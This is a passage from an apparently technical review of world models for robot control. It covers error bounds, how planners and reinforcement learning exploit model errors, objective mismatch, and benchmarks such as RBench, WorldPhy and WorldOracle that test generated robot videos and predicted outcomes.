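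Let $M_t$ be the overlap after $t$ steps. Both runs start in the same state, so $M_0 = 1$. From every shared state, the next-step distributions again share at least $1-e$, which gives

$$M_{t+1} \ge (1-e)\,M_t \quad\Rightarrow\quad M_H \ge (1-e)^H.$$

Only the part that the distributions don't share can make predicted success $\hat P$ differ from real success $P$:

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; 1-(1-e)^H$$

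If $e = 0.01$ and $H = 60$, the overlap is at least $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$, so predicted and real success can differ by up to 45 percentage points. An arm that takes five steps per second completes 60 steps in only 12 seconds.

The limit cannot be any lower, because some cases reach it. If a real gripper has a 1% chance per step of losing the apple for good and the model leaves this out, the model predicts 100% success over 60 steps and the robot achieves 55%, a gap of 45 points. Older proofs added up the errors, giving a limit of 60 points after 60 steps. After 100 steps their limit is 100 points, which is useless because no gap can be larger, while Lobel and Parr's is 63.

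This worst case requires every error to be harmful and irreversible. But many real errors concern only shadows or textures, and a policy can grip the apple again if it starts to slip.

In another respect the bound is too generous to real models, because $e$ has to hold in every situation the policy reaches, while developers usually measure an average error on recordings. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version for average errors, with an extra term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. Total variation is also a poor measure for images, since two pictures that differ only in faint camera noise count as completely different. For a video model, $e$ can therefore be close to 1, which makes the bound uninformative.

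Measured errors do grow with the length of the prediction. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested DIAMOND, a diffusion world model, on the video game Pong. Over 48 runs, the model overestimated the player's score by an average of 0.6 points after 100 steps and 23.9 points after 2,000.

A few steps caused most of the early errors. In 14 runs, there was already a gap after 100 steps. Li and colleagues replaced predicted steps with real ones until the model predicted the real result. This took 2.7 replacements on average when they chose steps by their effect on the score, and 6.0 when they chose the steps with the largest image errors. You can't tell from the average error per step which errors matter.

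### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Planning adds another problem, because a planner picks the plan with the best predicted outcome. Suppose 100 plans would each succeed 60% of the time, and a world model estimates their success rates with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The errors average zero, but the largest of the 100 is about 25 points on average, so the chosen plan has a predicted success rate of about 85% and a real one of 60%. The average overestimate is about 15 points with 10 plans and 32 points with 1,000.

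All the plans in this example are equally good, so the model's errors affect only the accuracy of the forecast. If the real success rates also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the plan that looks best is on average about 0.18 better than a typical plan, and its estimated success rate is about 0.18 too high. Planning with a noisy model can therefore still help, but the model's estimate for the chosen plan will be too high.

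Rare, large errors do more damage than frequent, small ones. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 60% success rate for 990 plans, but predicts certain success for ten others that always fail. Its average error is only 0.01, yet the planner will always choose one of those ten because they have the highest predicted success rate.

*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) describes both this problem and its opposite. An agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or it may act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. The calculation with 100 plans assumes independent errors, but similar plans tend to share errors, which weakens the effect. Reinforcement learning strengthens it because each update moves the policy towards whatever scored well, as with the G1 humanoid and its teleporting box.

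### Better predictions without better control

These examples show why a lower prediction error need not produce a better policy. Developers train the model to predict well but use it to earn reward, a problem that Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of cartpole, a simulated task in which a moving cart balances a pole. When they scored the models' predictions across the whole range of situations, they found no clear relationship between a model's score and the reward a planner earned with it.

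They then took one good model and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without hurting the prediction score. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the prediction score slightly improved. The plans made with the original and altered models looked similar except for a brief moment.

Newer work finds the same mismatch in video models. *World-in-World* (2025) reports that visual quality alone does not guarantee success at a task, and that how well the model responds to actions matters more. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) makes a similar point about the simulated people that robots practise with. Developers mostly judge these by how closely they resemble real people, which does not measure how much a robot learns from them.

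*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the remedies. In one, Eysenbach and colleagues train the model and the policy on the same objective, which sets a lower limit on the real reward. Lambert and colleagues tried a simpler method, giving more weight to training data close to an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Models trained only on data very close to the path did worse, because the controller sometimes strayed from it. The weighting also neglects unusual situations, where accidents are more likely.

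### Right only where it matters

A model can also be wrong about most of the world without affecting a decision. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise with the Bellman update, a standard calculation that adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\; s'}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big]$$

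Here $\pi$ is a policy, $v$ is a function that assigns a value to each state, and $s'$ is the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of functions if this calculation gives the same result under both models in every state.

If the reward and $v$ depend only on where the apple is, a model can leave out the glass beside the bowl and still be value equivalent to reality, provided the glass doesn't affect the apple. It would be as good as a perfect model for planning this task, but it would not predict that the arm is about to knock the glass over. If engineers add a function that counts broken glasses, the model is no longer value equivalent. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until only the true one remains. Whether a model is good enough for safety therefore depends on which harms the engineers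 have listed. Wang and colleagues see this risk in models such as TD-MPC2, which learn only what planning for a task requires.

Safety information can also be missing because the sensors didn't record it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an experiment in which a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter, which overrides the robot's actions when it predicts harm, was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The filter did so in all 20 trials when its world model used both ordinary camera images and infrared, but failed in 85% of trials when the model used only the ordinary camera.

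Overall accuracy hid much of this difference because most cases were safe. A simple classifier using the camera model's internal state correctly labeled wax as safe or overheated in 87% of cases. When both classes counted equally, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues had the robot tip an opaque bottle of rice. The camera could show a spill once it happened but not whether the bottle was full. For more than half of the movements that caused spills, the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor on the finger made this mistake only once.

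### The exploitability theorem

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, from May 2026, examines whether a wrong model can at least rank policies correctly. Let $J(\pi)$ be the real expected total reward of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ the one in the world model. The model is exploitable if the available policies include two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

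In other words, the model prefers the policy that is worse in reality.

The main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an "open subset", meaning that the set includes some policy and all the policies that result from slightly changing its action probabilities independently in each state. On such a set, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does. The only other exception is when all the policies earn the same reward, either in reality or in the model.

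Part of this is true by definition, since a model with a different ranking must either reverse some pair of policies or disagree about a tie. The theorem adds that, on such a set, a model that disagrees about a tie, for example by failing to distinguish two policies that should be ranked differently, also reverses some pair.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the predicted reward and lowers the real one, a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. If no such change exists anywhere in the open subset, the two rewards always rise and fall together there. Both rewards are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, so this agreement extends to all policies, and both rewards rank them the same way. The argument also applies when only nearly optimal policies are considered,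 because they too contain an open subset.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a policy that observes the full state. A robot arm that works from camera images meets neither condition, and the paper leaves these cases to future work. The theorem also counts every reversal, however small.

A second result limits the size of reversals. It assumes a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and transition probabilities that differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation. The model then never reverses a pair by more than $\varepsilon$ in both reality and the model, as long as the effective planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is no longer than

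$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this "safe horizon" is 11 steps. At 60 steps, the result only rules out reversals larger than about 22, out of a maximum total reward of 60. Actual reversals can be much smaller than this limit. In the paper's two exploitable examples, they were 0.66 and 4.35, where the limits were 8.8 and 8.5.

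### Robots with fewer policies to choose from

Real robots never have every possible policy available, so the theorem's relevance depends on how engineers restrict the choice.

A speed limit removes fast movements, but a policy that can choose freely among the slow ones in every state still has an open set of options, so the theorem's argument still applies. The limit reduces the harm an exploiting policy can do, but not the chance that training finds one.

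Fine-tuning only a small part of a policy is a stronger restriction. Yin and colleagues froze a robot's policy and trained a small network that chose its noise input. Changing one number in such a network changes the behaviour in many states at once, so the reachable policies form a thin slice of all policies, and the theorem doesn't cover them. A wrong model can be harmless on such a slice. In an example from the theorem's paper, where the policies have a single adjustable number, a model whose transition probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 14 percentage points still ranks all the policies correctly, but two other wrong models reverse some pairs. The first step of the proof still works here: if any adjustment raises predicted reward and lowers real reward, a reversed pair exists.

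If engineers choose from a shortlist of, say, five finished policies, the theorem doesn't apply either. The paper states that exploitation persists on finite sets, but its counterexample doesn't support such a strong claim, because every possible model in it ranks the three available policies correctly. The counterexample does show that a guarantee from the theory of reward hacking doesn't carry over. The paper leaves open which conditions would rule out exploitation.

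The error bound gives one such condition. If predicted and real success never differ by more than $B$, the model correctly ranks any two policies whose real success rates are more than $2B$ apart. With the bound of 45 points from the earlier example, those rates would have to differ by more than 90 points. A shortlist helps in practice because engineers can run all five policies on the robot.

### What recordings cannot settle

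More recordings of the same kind usually reduce a model's errors, but they can't fix errors caused by actions missing from the recordings or by hidden causes that affected both the action and the outcome.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a world model trained on data without right turns. A safety filter built on this model classified situations as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid a collision. This error was cautious, but a model that predicted impossibly sharp right turns would have fitted the same data equally well and made the filter too permissive.

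Hidden causes can make a helpful action look harmful. In the earlier apple example, wet and dry apples look the same on camera. Suppose half the apples are wet, and the operators squeeze 90% of the wet apples hard but only 10% of the dry ones.

| | Hard squeeze | Gentle squeeze |
|---|---|---|
| Wet apples that slip | 30% | 60% |
| Dry apples that slip | 2% | 4% |
| Slips in the recordings | 27% | 10% |
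| Slips if the robot always squeezes this way | 16% | 32% |

Squeezing hard halves the risk of a slip for every apple, but the recordings show slips in 27% of hard squeezes and only 10% of gentle ones, because most of the apples squeezed hard were wet. A world model that fits the recordings perfectly will therefore predict that a gentle squeeze is safer. A million more recordings of the same kind would only make the two percentages more precise. To correct the model, the engineers have to record wetness or have the robot choose its squeeze at random.

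Videos of people combine these problems, since they record neither the actions nor what the person feels, such as weight and grip. Yu and colleagues point out that resetting the scene and trying again doesn't solve this, because the network that infers the actions from the video also makes errors. Any result about the effect of an action then describes this network and the world model together. Testing the world model itself requires resetting a real scene, sending the robot different commands and comparing the outcomes.

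### The exploitability gap

Yu and colleagues propose a direct measure of exploitation. Let $\hat\pi$ be a policy optimised against the world model. Its exploitability gap is its predicted value minus its real value:

$$\text{XGap} = \hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$$

In Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball game, the controller with the highest dream score scored 1,893 steps higher in the dream than in the actual game, while the controller trained at the temperature that gave the best actual score scored 174 steps lower in the dream.

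A final success rate can't replace this measure. A policy might improve from 50% to 60% success on the real robot while the world model predicts 95%. The training would have helped, but anyone who used that prediction to decide whether the robot was ready would be badly misled.

In June 2026, Yu and colleagues surveyed about forty studies that use world models to train, test or guide policies, and found essentially none that reported the gap. Most reported similarity to recorded video, success at the final task, or both. About a dozen checked whether the world model ranked fixed policies in the same order as real or simulated trials, but this does not measure the effect of optimisation. The survey relied on the measurements listed in its own tables and did not check every appendix, so it may have missed some measurements.

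*Dream-MPC* (2026) does report such a comparison in an appendix. On a simulated task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing upright, predicted and actual rewards differed only slightly across three training runs with ten test episodes each. *Dream-MPC* suggests that the gap stayed small because the prediction horizon was short and the system planned afresh at every step. The result fits the theory but comes from a single simulated task.

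In November, Li and colleagues found that another model, LeWM, was much less accurate. LeWM, which predicts compressed features instead of images, predicted success in 21 of 23 failed attempts to move a cube with a simulated arm. In one attempt, the arm dropped the cube, but LeWM predicted that the arm would pick it up again. These figures cover only failures, so they don't give the average gap between predicted and actual outcomes.

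The gap between predicted and real success rates is easier to interpret if developers also measure it for the policy before optimisation. If the model already overestimated that policy's success rate by 20 points and overestimates the optimised policy's by 25, exploitation explains little of the error. Using few trials makes the measured gap imprecise, because a real success rate of 60% measured in 20 attempts has a standard error of 11 points.

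Measuring the gap also requires running policies that may have learned to exploit the model. Yu and colleagues recommend executing only a safe subset. This protects the robot and the people around it, but the result may look too favourable because it leaves out the policies whose errors would do the most harm.

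## Benchmark tests of generated rollouts

To measure exploitation, developers have to optimise a policy against the world model and then run it on a robot. Most benchmarks require less work, scoring rollouts that each model generates from the same starting images. A high score can mean that the video looks real, that it matches the instruction or that it shows the correct outcome, but only the last of these is much use for predicting what a robot will do.

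### Eight levels of evidence

Yu and colleagues sort existing tests into eight levels, L0 to L7, by how directly they bear on decisions. The questions below apply these levels to the robot with the apple and the bowl.

| Level | What the test measures | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Visual plausibility | Does the video look like real camera footage? |
| L1 | Match with a recorded future | Does it resemble what the camera recorded next? |
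| L2 | Match with the instruction | Does the robot move the apple, and not the pear? |
| L3 | Physical plausibility | Does the apple stay solid and fall when the gripper opens? |
| L4 | Response to actions | If the gripper closes two centimetres to the side, does the apple stay on the table? |
| L5 | Reward and outcome | Does the model correctly predict whether the apple reaches the bowl? |
| L6 | Ranking of policies | Does the model prefer the policy that succeeds more often in reality? |
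| L7 | Better decisions | Does a robot that uses the model get more apples into the bowl? |

Yu and colleagues caution that the levels do not form a single scale. The levels mix several distinctions that only partly overlap, such as whether a policy reacts to the predictions and whether training has optimised that policy against the model. A model can therefore do badly at the lowest level and well at the highest. V-JEPA 2, for example, helps robots plan although it predicts features instead of realistic images.

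A result at L7 is also hard to interpret alone. It depends on the reward model, the training algorithm and the data as well as the world model, so engineers can't tell from a bad result which part to fix. Yu and colleagues consider L4 a strong candidate for the minimum requirement, because a model that ignores the actions it is given can still do well on L0 to L3.

### Scoring a video by watching it

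In most tests at L0, L2 and L3, a person or a judge model watches the video. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (Deng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduced RBench, a widely used test of this kind. It has 650 starting images with instructions, 250 grouped by task type and 400 by robot type.

The judge model is given a grid of frames taken at regular intervals from the generated video, along with a checklist. It checks for objects that float, pass through each other, appear from nowhere or move with the robot without touching it, and for steps that the robot left out or did in the wrong order. Separate software measures how much the robot moves, so that a smooth video in which nothing happens doesn't score well. Sampling frames reduces the computation the test needs, but the test can miss a grasp that goes wrong in the fraction of a second between two frames.

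Deng and colleagues tested 25 models, and the best, Wan 2.6, scored 0.607 out of 1. It did better with four-legged robots (0.723) than on common manipulation tasks (0.546), and most of the other models also did better at generating walking than object handling. OpenAI's Sora v2 Pro came 17th with 0.362. Deng and colleagues think that models made for entertainment tend to produce smooth, cinematic video rather than precise motion, although Sora's interface also failed to produce about 50 of the 650 videos.

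Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *WorldPhy*, use 300 robot tasks and score each video on seven pass-or-fail criteria:

- Arms and objects don't appear, disappear or turn into something else.
- Shapes and deformations fit the material.
- Joints stay connected and move only as far as they can.
- Solid things don't pass through each other.
- Objects respond to the robot only through contact.
- Objects rest, fall and collide in a plausible way.
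- The video follows the instruction.

All 13 models scored lowest on two criteria, one covering contact and the other covering resting, falling and colliding. The best three models (Kling 3.0, MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.0) scored about 6.6 out of 7 overall, but each failed these two criteria in 14 to 17% of videos. The six best models did worst on views from a camera on the robot's wrist, which many robot policies rely on.

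*Cosmos 3* describes Cosmos HUE, an Nvidia benchmark that uses people as judges. For each of 100 prompts, a language model writes up to 20 yes-or-no questions, and reviewers add more after watching videos from the leading models. Two people answer each question independently, and a reviewer settles disagreements. The models' scores for video generated from text spanned about ten points with human judges, compared with about four on an automated benchmark with the same prompts. Nvidia attributes the wider spread to people catching rare failures that judge models miss.

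In the version that starts from an image, real videos scored 94.4, Google's Veo 3.1 scored 89.7 and Cosmos3-Super scored 89.6. The score averages questions about very different things, including whether the right objects are present, so a generated video can score close to real footage and still get the grasp wrong. If a video has 20 questions, a wrong answer about the grasp would lower its score by five points, about the gap between Veo and real videos.

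### One model in first and eighth place

Benchmarks of this kind can rank the same model very differently. When Nvidia ran RBench, Cosmos3-Nano scored 58.4% and Cosmos3-Super 58.1%, ahead of every other open model. Wan2.2-A14B scored 50.7%, the same as in Deng and colleagues' own test. In *WorldPhy*, Wan2.2-A14B came fourth with 6.26 out of 7, and Cosmos 3 came eighth with 4.93.

The prompts may be part of the reason. Nvidia had a language model rewrite them into the structured format used in Cosmos 3's training, whereas *WorldPhy* gives each model a short English instruction and an image. The tasks and the judges also differ. Nvidia's human tests don't settle the matter, because neither is limited to robots. They put Super about one point ahead of Wan2.2-A14B on Cosmos HUE and 11 points ahead on videos of people handling objects.

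The choice of judge model can also affect benchmark results. Nvidia reports that it could not reproduce the public leaderboard of another benchmark, PAIBench-G, and used a different judge model for its own comparison. A developer choosing between two models should therefore test them on the intended robot and prompts instead of relying on their published ranks.

### How often judges agree with people

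Deng and colleagues had 30 people compare videos from ten of the 25 models side by side. The ranking that resulted was almost the same as RBench's, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical. (*Cosmos 3* gives this figure for all 25 models, but the human study covered only ten.)

A correlation between averages is weak evidence that a judge is right about individual videos. The judge can be wrong about many of them and still rank the models correctly, as long as its errors affect all models about equally. Chu and colleagues also checked individual verdicts. Four people with robotics experience rated about 2,000 generated videos, giving more than 12,000 ratings, each on a single criterion. The researchers used most of these ratings to train a judge called WorldPhyReward and kept 1,400 for testing. The test set was balanced between passes and failures, so guessing would be right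 about half the time.

| Judge model | All criteria | Contact | Resting, falling and colliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPhyReward | 73.7% | 69.5% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.1% | 69.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.8% | 59.8% | 60.8% |

The specially trained judge was slightly better than the best general one overall, but slightly worse on the two criteria that the generators fail most often. It correctly predicted which of two videos people prefer for 39 of 50 pairs from generators in its training data and 38 of 50 pairs from other generators. The best competing video-scoring model was right for 25 and 28 pairs, respectively.

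The judge gets three in ten contact verdicts wrong, so the small differences between the top three models in *WorldPhy* mean little. The errors are a bigger problem if developers use the judge as a reward, because reinforcement learning can train a model to exploit them. Chu and colleagues plan to use WorldPhyReward to guide the training of world models. After such training, a model's *WorldPhy* score could rise because its physics improved or because it learned to exploit the judge's errors.

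### Good video and useful video

Even a perfect judge of video quality might not identify the model that helps a robot most. In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on both video quality and usefulness to a robot, using a simulated two-armed robot. They scored the videos on 16 measures, including sharpness, smoothness, depth and contact, and averaged the results into one score.

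The researchers then used the world models in three ways. First, the models generated extra training data for a robot policy, and the researchers measured how much the policy improved. Second, a policy acted inside the world model, and the researchers compared its success rate there with its success rate in the simulator. Third, the world model generated a video of the task, a second network inferred the actions from the video, and the simulated robot carried them out.

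Shang and colleagues found that high visual quality did not necessarily lead to good results on these jobs. Yu and colleagues wrote that the two kinds of test ranked the models differently. But the average video score agreed closely with the opinions of 70 human annotators, who evaluated 3,500 videos. Agreement with people therefore shows that an automated score captures what viewers notice, which may not include the details a robot needs.

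One of the 16 measures is meant to test whether a model follows instructions for different actions. *WorldArena* gives the model three instructions for the same starting image and measures how much the three videos differ. A model that ignores the instructions gets a low score, but a model that generates three different wrong movements can score as well as one that gets all three right.

Yu and colleagues also cite RoboWM-Bench, which converts generated videos of robots or human hands into actions and runs them in simulation. In its tests, video quality did not reliably predict whether the actions completed the task. The result in this benchmark and in two of *WorldArena*'s jobs also depends on the network that extracts the actions. Both benchmarks use a simulator in place of a real robot. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) adds touch data, reinforcement learning inside the world model and some real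 robots.

### Replaying real actions

Comparing a generated video with a recording of what really happened shows whether the outcome is correct, not just plausible. Physics-IQ does this for scenes without robots. In this benchmark, a model continues videos of 396 physical events, and each continuation is compared with the real recording. A score of 100 means that the continuation differs from the recording no more than two recordings of the same event differ from each other. Cosmos3-Super came within five points of real video when people judged the videos, but on Physics-IQ it scored 43.8 when given one frame and 59.7 when given three seconds of video. The two tests use different scenes and scales, but plausible continuations are clearly much easier to generate than correct ones.

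*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to robots. A person or a policy controls a real robot while the cameras and the control software record the episode. The world model then receives the first images and the recorded low-level actions, and generates the whole episode. If the robot missed an object, the generated episode should also show a miss.

The test set has 335 episodes:

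- 100 with a person controlling an AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot
- 75 with a person controlling a YAM, another two-armed robot
- 100 with a person using their own hands
- 60 with a policy controlling the AgiBot G2, which adds hesitation, jitter and corrections

The four tasks are picking fruit, hanging a towel, pouring water and pulling a drawer. They cover rigid objects, soft objects, liquids and objects with moving parts, and their outcomes are easy to see. An episode with a human operator lasts about two minutes and contains several attempts, about 40% of which fail.

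Duan and colleagues compare the generated episode with the recording in four ways.

1. For the outcome, a judge model looks at the generated frame at the end of each attempt. It decides whether statements about the real outcome are true there, for example that the gripper is holding the green cup.
2. For alignment, software finds matching features of the arm and the objects in both videos and measures how far apart they are.
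3. For local fidelity, it compares the appearance of the arm and the objects and ignores the background.
4. For models that generate several camera views, it checks whether the arm is in the right place in all of them.

All scores run from 0 to 100, and the overall score for a single camera is the average of the first three. To validate the measures, 119 people viewed 128 pairs of predictions alongside the real recording and chose the better prediction in each pair on each measure. The scores agreed with 88 to 93% of their choices. In another check, blurring the arm and objects lowered the fidelity score in proportion to the blur, while blurring only the background had no effect.

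### The false grasp

In the opening example of *WorldOracle*, a robot tries to pick up a piece of fruit and misses, but the world model shows the fruit in the gripper, which is the same mistake as in the earlier apple example.

A judge watching only the generated video could easily pass a rollout with this error. *WorldPhy*'s contact criterion would catch it if the video showed a gap between the gripper and the fruit, but if the model closes that gap by shifting the fruit slightly, nothing looks wrong.

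Measuring the arm's position can also miss a wrong outcome, because the arm may be in the right place. In an example with drawers, the prediction scored 80.8 for alignment but zero for the outcome because it showed a drawer open that the robot had closed. Conversely, in an example with towels, a model correctly showed the gripper holding the yellow towel but scored only 9.7 for alignment because the arm and towel were far from their real positions.

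Duan and colleagues had anticipated the bias towards success. In their training data for the AgiBot G2, about 20% of the attempts in each episode are failed or clumsy. Still, none of the models trained on these data predicted outcomes reliably.

### Long episodes, arms and objects

The table shows the results for the AgiBot G2 with a human operator. Cosmos 3 here is the Nano version.

| Model | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, full episode | Alignment, full episode | Outcome, full episode |
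|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.86 | 63.33 | 73.49 | 60.26 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.99 | 26.60 | 25.26 | 33.43 |
| DreamDojo | 50.56 | 27.08 | 18.10 | 37.97 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.59 | 30.40 | 29.44 | 38.31 |
| IRASim | 49.20 | 35.04 | 37.60 | 42.06 |

Every model got worse over time, but at different rates. Cosmos 3 ranked second in the first 30 seconds and last over full episodes, so relying on a short test can lead to choosing the wrong model for a long task. GE-Sim 2.0 scored 86.1 over the first ten seconds. Imagined training often uses only a few seconds of prediction at a time, so the early scores are more relevant to policies trained this way than the two-minute ones.

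GE-Sim 2.0, which receives the arm's pose as a drawing in the camera image, scored 73.49 for alignment but only 60.26 for outcomes over full episodes. It placed the arm almost perfectly across all camera views, scoring 96.96. The 13-point gap between alignment and outcome is weak evidence by itself because the two scores measure different things. Splitting the alignment score into arm and object is more informative. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model scored lower for objects than for robot arms or human hands, and this held for every robot. Dong and colleagues found the same when they compared the outlines of hands and objects.

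In the episodes controlled by a policy, GE-Sim 2.0 scored much higher than IRASim on alignment (78.7 to 51.6) but slightly lower on outcomes (57.0 to 62.2). With only 60 episodes, the difference in outcomes could be chance.

A model could get an outcome score of about 60 while missing every failure. This would happen if 40% of attempts failed, each attempt was scored on one statement, and the model followed the arm perfectly but showed every attempt succeeding. GE-Sim 2.0 may well do better than this on failures, but the average score cannot show it, so the score on failed attempts is the one that matters for safety.

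### A lenient judge

The outcome measure depends on a judge model, and one of Duan and colleagues' checks suggests that this model accepts too many statements. They first tested it on the real final frames, and it correctly accepted every statement. This shows that it doesn't reject correct outcomes, but it might still accept wrong ones.

In a second check, they took 40 moments at which something had changed, such as a drawer closing, and replaced the final frame with the one from the previous attempt. This made the statement about the new outcome false, so a perfect judge would have given a score of zero. The score fell by only 67.9% on average, so the judge apparently accepted about a third of the false statements. If it does the same with generated video, a measured score of 60 would correspond to a true score of about 41.

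On the YAM robot, Cosmos 3 had a higher outcome score than GE-Sim 2.0 over full episodes (62.9 against 49.4), although its local fidelity was only 16.0. In the tests with human hands, JointControlVideo kept an outcome score of about 56 while its alignment fell from 57 to 24 and its fidelity from 21 to 8. Duan and colleagues conclude that models can preserve coarse physical plausibility for a long time. The judge may also score frames leniently when the hand and the object have become hard to recognise.

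### What WorldOracle leaves open

The benchmark has only four tasks, chosen because their outcomes are easy to see. A loose screw or a cracked glass would be harder to judge. The scores also treat all wrong outcomes alike, so missing a real spill lowers a model's score as much as predicting one that didn't happen.

The comparison between models is not controlled, because each started from its own pretrained version and kept its own way of taking in actions. For the AgiBot G2, the models trained on data collected for the benchmark. For the YAM, they trained on a public dataset with different scenes, and for human hands they had no extra training data. Duan and colleagues therefore advise against using the scores to compare the difficulty of the three settings. They also treat the advantage of drawing the arm into the image as a hypothesis, since GE-Sim 2.0 differs from the other models in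 several ways. One difference is that its pretraining used an earlier AgiBot robot that resembles the G2. In the first 30 seconds, its lead over the next best model was 19.9 points on the G2 but only 6.8 on the YAM.

The researchers come from AgiBot, Nvidia and several universities, and the two companies built some of the models in the test. GE-Sim 2.0, which came first on AgiBot's robot, is AgiBot's own model. A company that designs a benchmark chooses its tasks, robots and measures, and those choices could favor its own model. This doesn't make the result wrong, and others can repeat the test because the data and evaluation code are public. An independent replication on another robot would be stronger evidence than another entry on the leaderboard.

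Replaying recorded actions also has limits that more data of this kind would not remove. The most direct test at L4 would compare two actions from the same situation, but each starting point comes with only one action sequence. The test also runs in open loop, so no policy reacts to the model's mistakes. Each recording shows only one outcome, so a model loses points for predicting another that was equally possible.

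### Does the pattern recur?

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOlympiad 2.0*, tested five models on 500 cases each. Besides having a judge model watch the videos, they track points on the handled object, estimate their depth and reconstruct the object's path in three dimensions. They compare the real path $f$ with the generated path $g$ as follows:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\|f-g\|}{\|f\|+\|g\|}$$

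Here $\|\cdot\|$ measures the size of a movement. If the generated object moves in the right direction but only half as far as the real one, the difference is 0.5 times the real movement and the sum is 1.5 times, so the score is 0.67. If the real object stays still and the generated one rises, the score is 0, so this measure would detect a false grasp. The path score compares positions at the same fraction of the path, whatever the speed. The velocity score compares velocities at the same moment, so a pause lowers it but not the path score.

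| Model | Overall score | Path | Velocity | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 0.643 | 0.239 | 0.146 | 0.595 |
| LingBot-VA | 0.519 | 0.246 | 0.159 | 0.608 |
| Long-WAM | 0.496 | 0.243 | 0.157 | 0.512 |
| Fast-WAM | 0.454 | 0.242 | 0.156 | 0.487 |
| Cosmos 3 (policy version) | 0.439 | 0.382 | 0.183 | 0.435 |

GR00T had the best overall score but the worst path and velocity scores, while Cosmos 3 had the reverse. The ten human raters also ranked GR00T near the top and Cosmos 3 last. Wang and colleagues conclude that good visual ratings can hide severe errors in movement.

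However, GR00T is a policy, not a world model, and its videos show a physics simulator carrying out the actions it chose. Its poor path score therefore means that it moved the objects differently from the reference, not that a model mispredicted the consequences. Cosmos 3's lead is also fragile, since its path score was 0.434 on public tasks but 0.174 on tasks the researchers built themselves.

LingBot-VA, Long-WAM and Fast-WAM offer a fairer comparison, because all three ran on the same cases. Their human ratings ranged from 0.487 to 0.608, while their path scores differed by only 0.004. How closely the objects' motion matched the reference therefore does not explain why people preferred one model's videos.

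This supports *WorldOracle*'s finding that a good-looking rollout can contain the wrong movement. It can't confirm the finding that models mispredict the results of given actions, because the models in *WorldOlympiad 2.0* received an instruction and initial observations instead of the recorded actions. A robot can put a bowl on a stack by more than one route, but the path score penalises any route that differs from the reference. The score also leaves out rotation and contact forces, so a full cup carried upside down along the right path could still get a perfect score.

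## Predicting how a robot policy will perform before it runs

A team with several finished policies wants to know which one to put on the robot and how often it will fail. The team can use a world model to estimate both without moving any hardware, but only if somebody has checked the model's estimates. For this check, the team picks a few policies that it can test on the robot. Each policy attempts the same tasks from the same starting images, both on the robot and in closed loop inside the world model. A person or a judge model counts the successes in each setting, and the team compares the success rates.

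### Ranking and failure rates

Most studies report the Pearson correlation. If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, $\hat R_i$ the predicted one, and the bars mark averages over all policies, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(\hat R_i - \bar{\hat R})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2\ \sum_i (\hat R_i - \bar{\hat R})^2}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the predicted rates rise in a straight line with the real ones. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) looks at the ranking instead. For each policy, it finds the other policies that the model places on the wrong side of it and takes the largest real gap among them. It then averages these gaps over all $n$ policies:

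$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{j}\ |R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[(\hat R_i<\hat R_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the model gets the order of the two policies wrong and 0 otherwise, so a perfect ranking gives an MMRV of 0.

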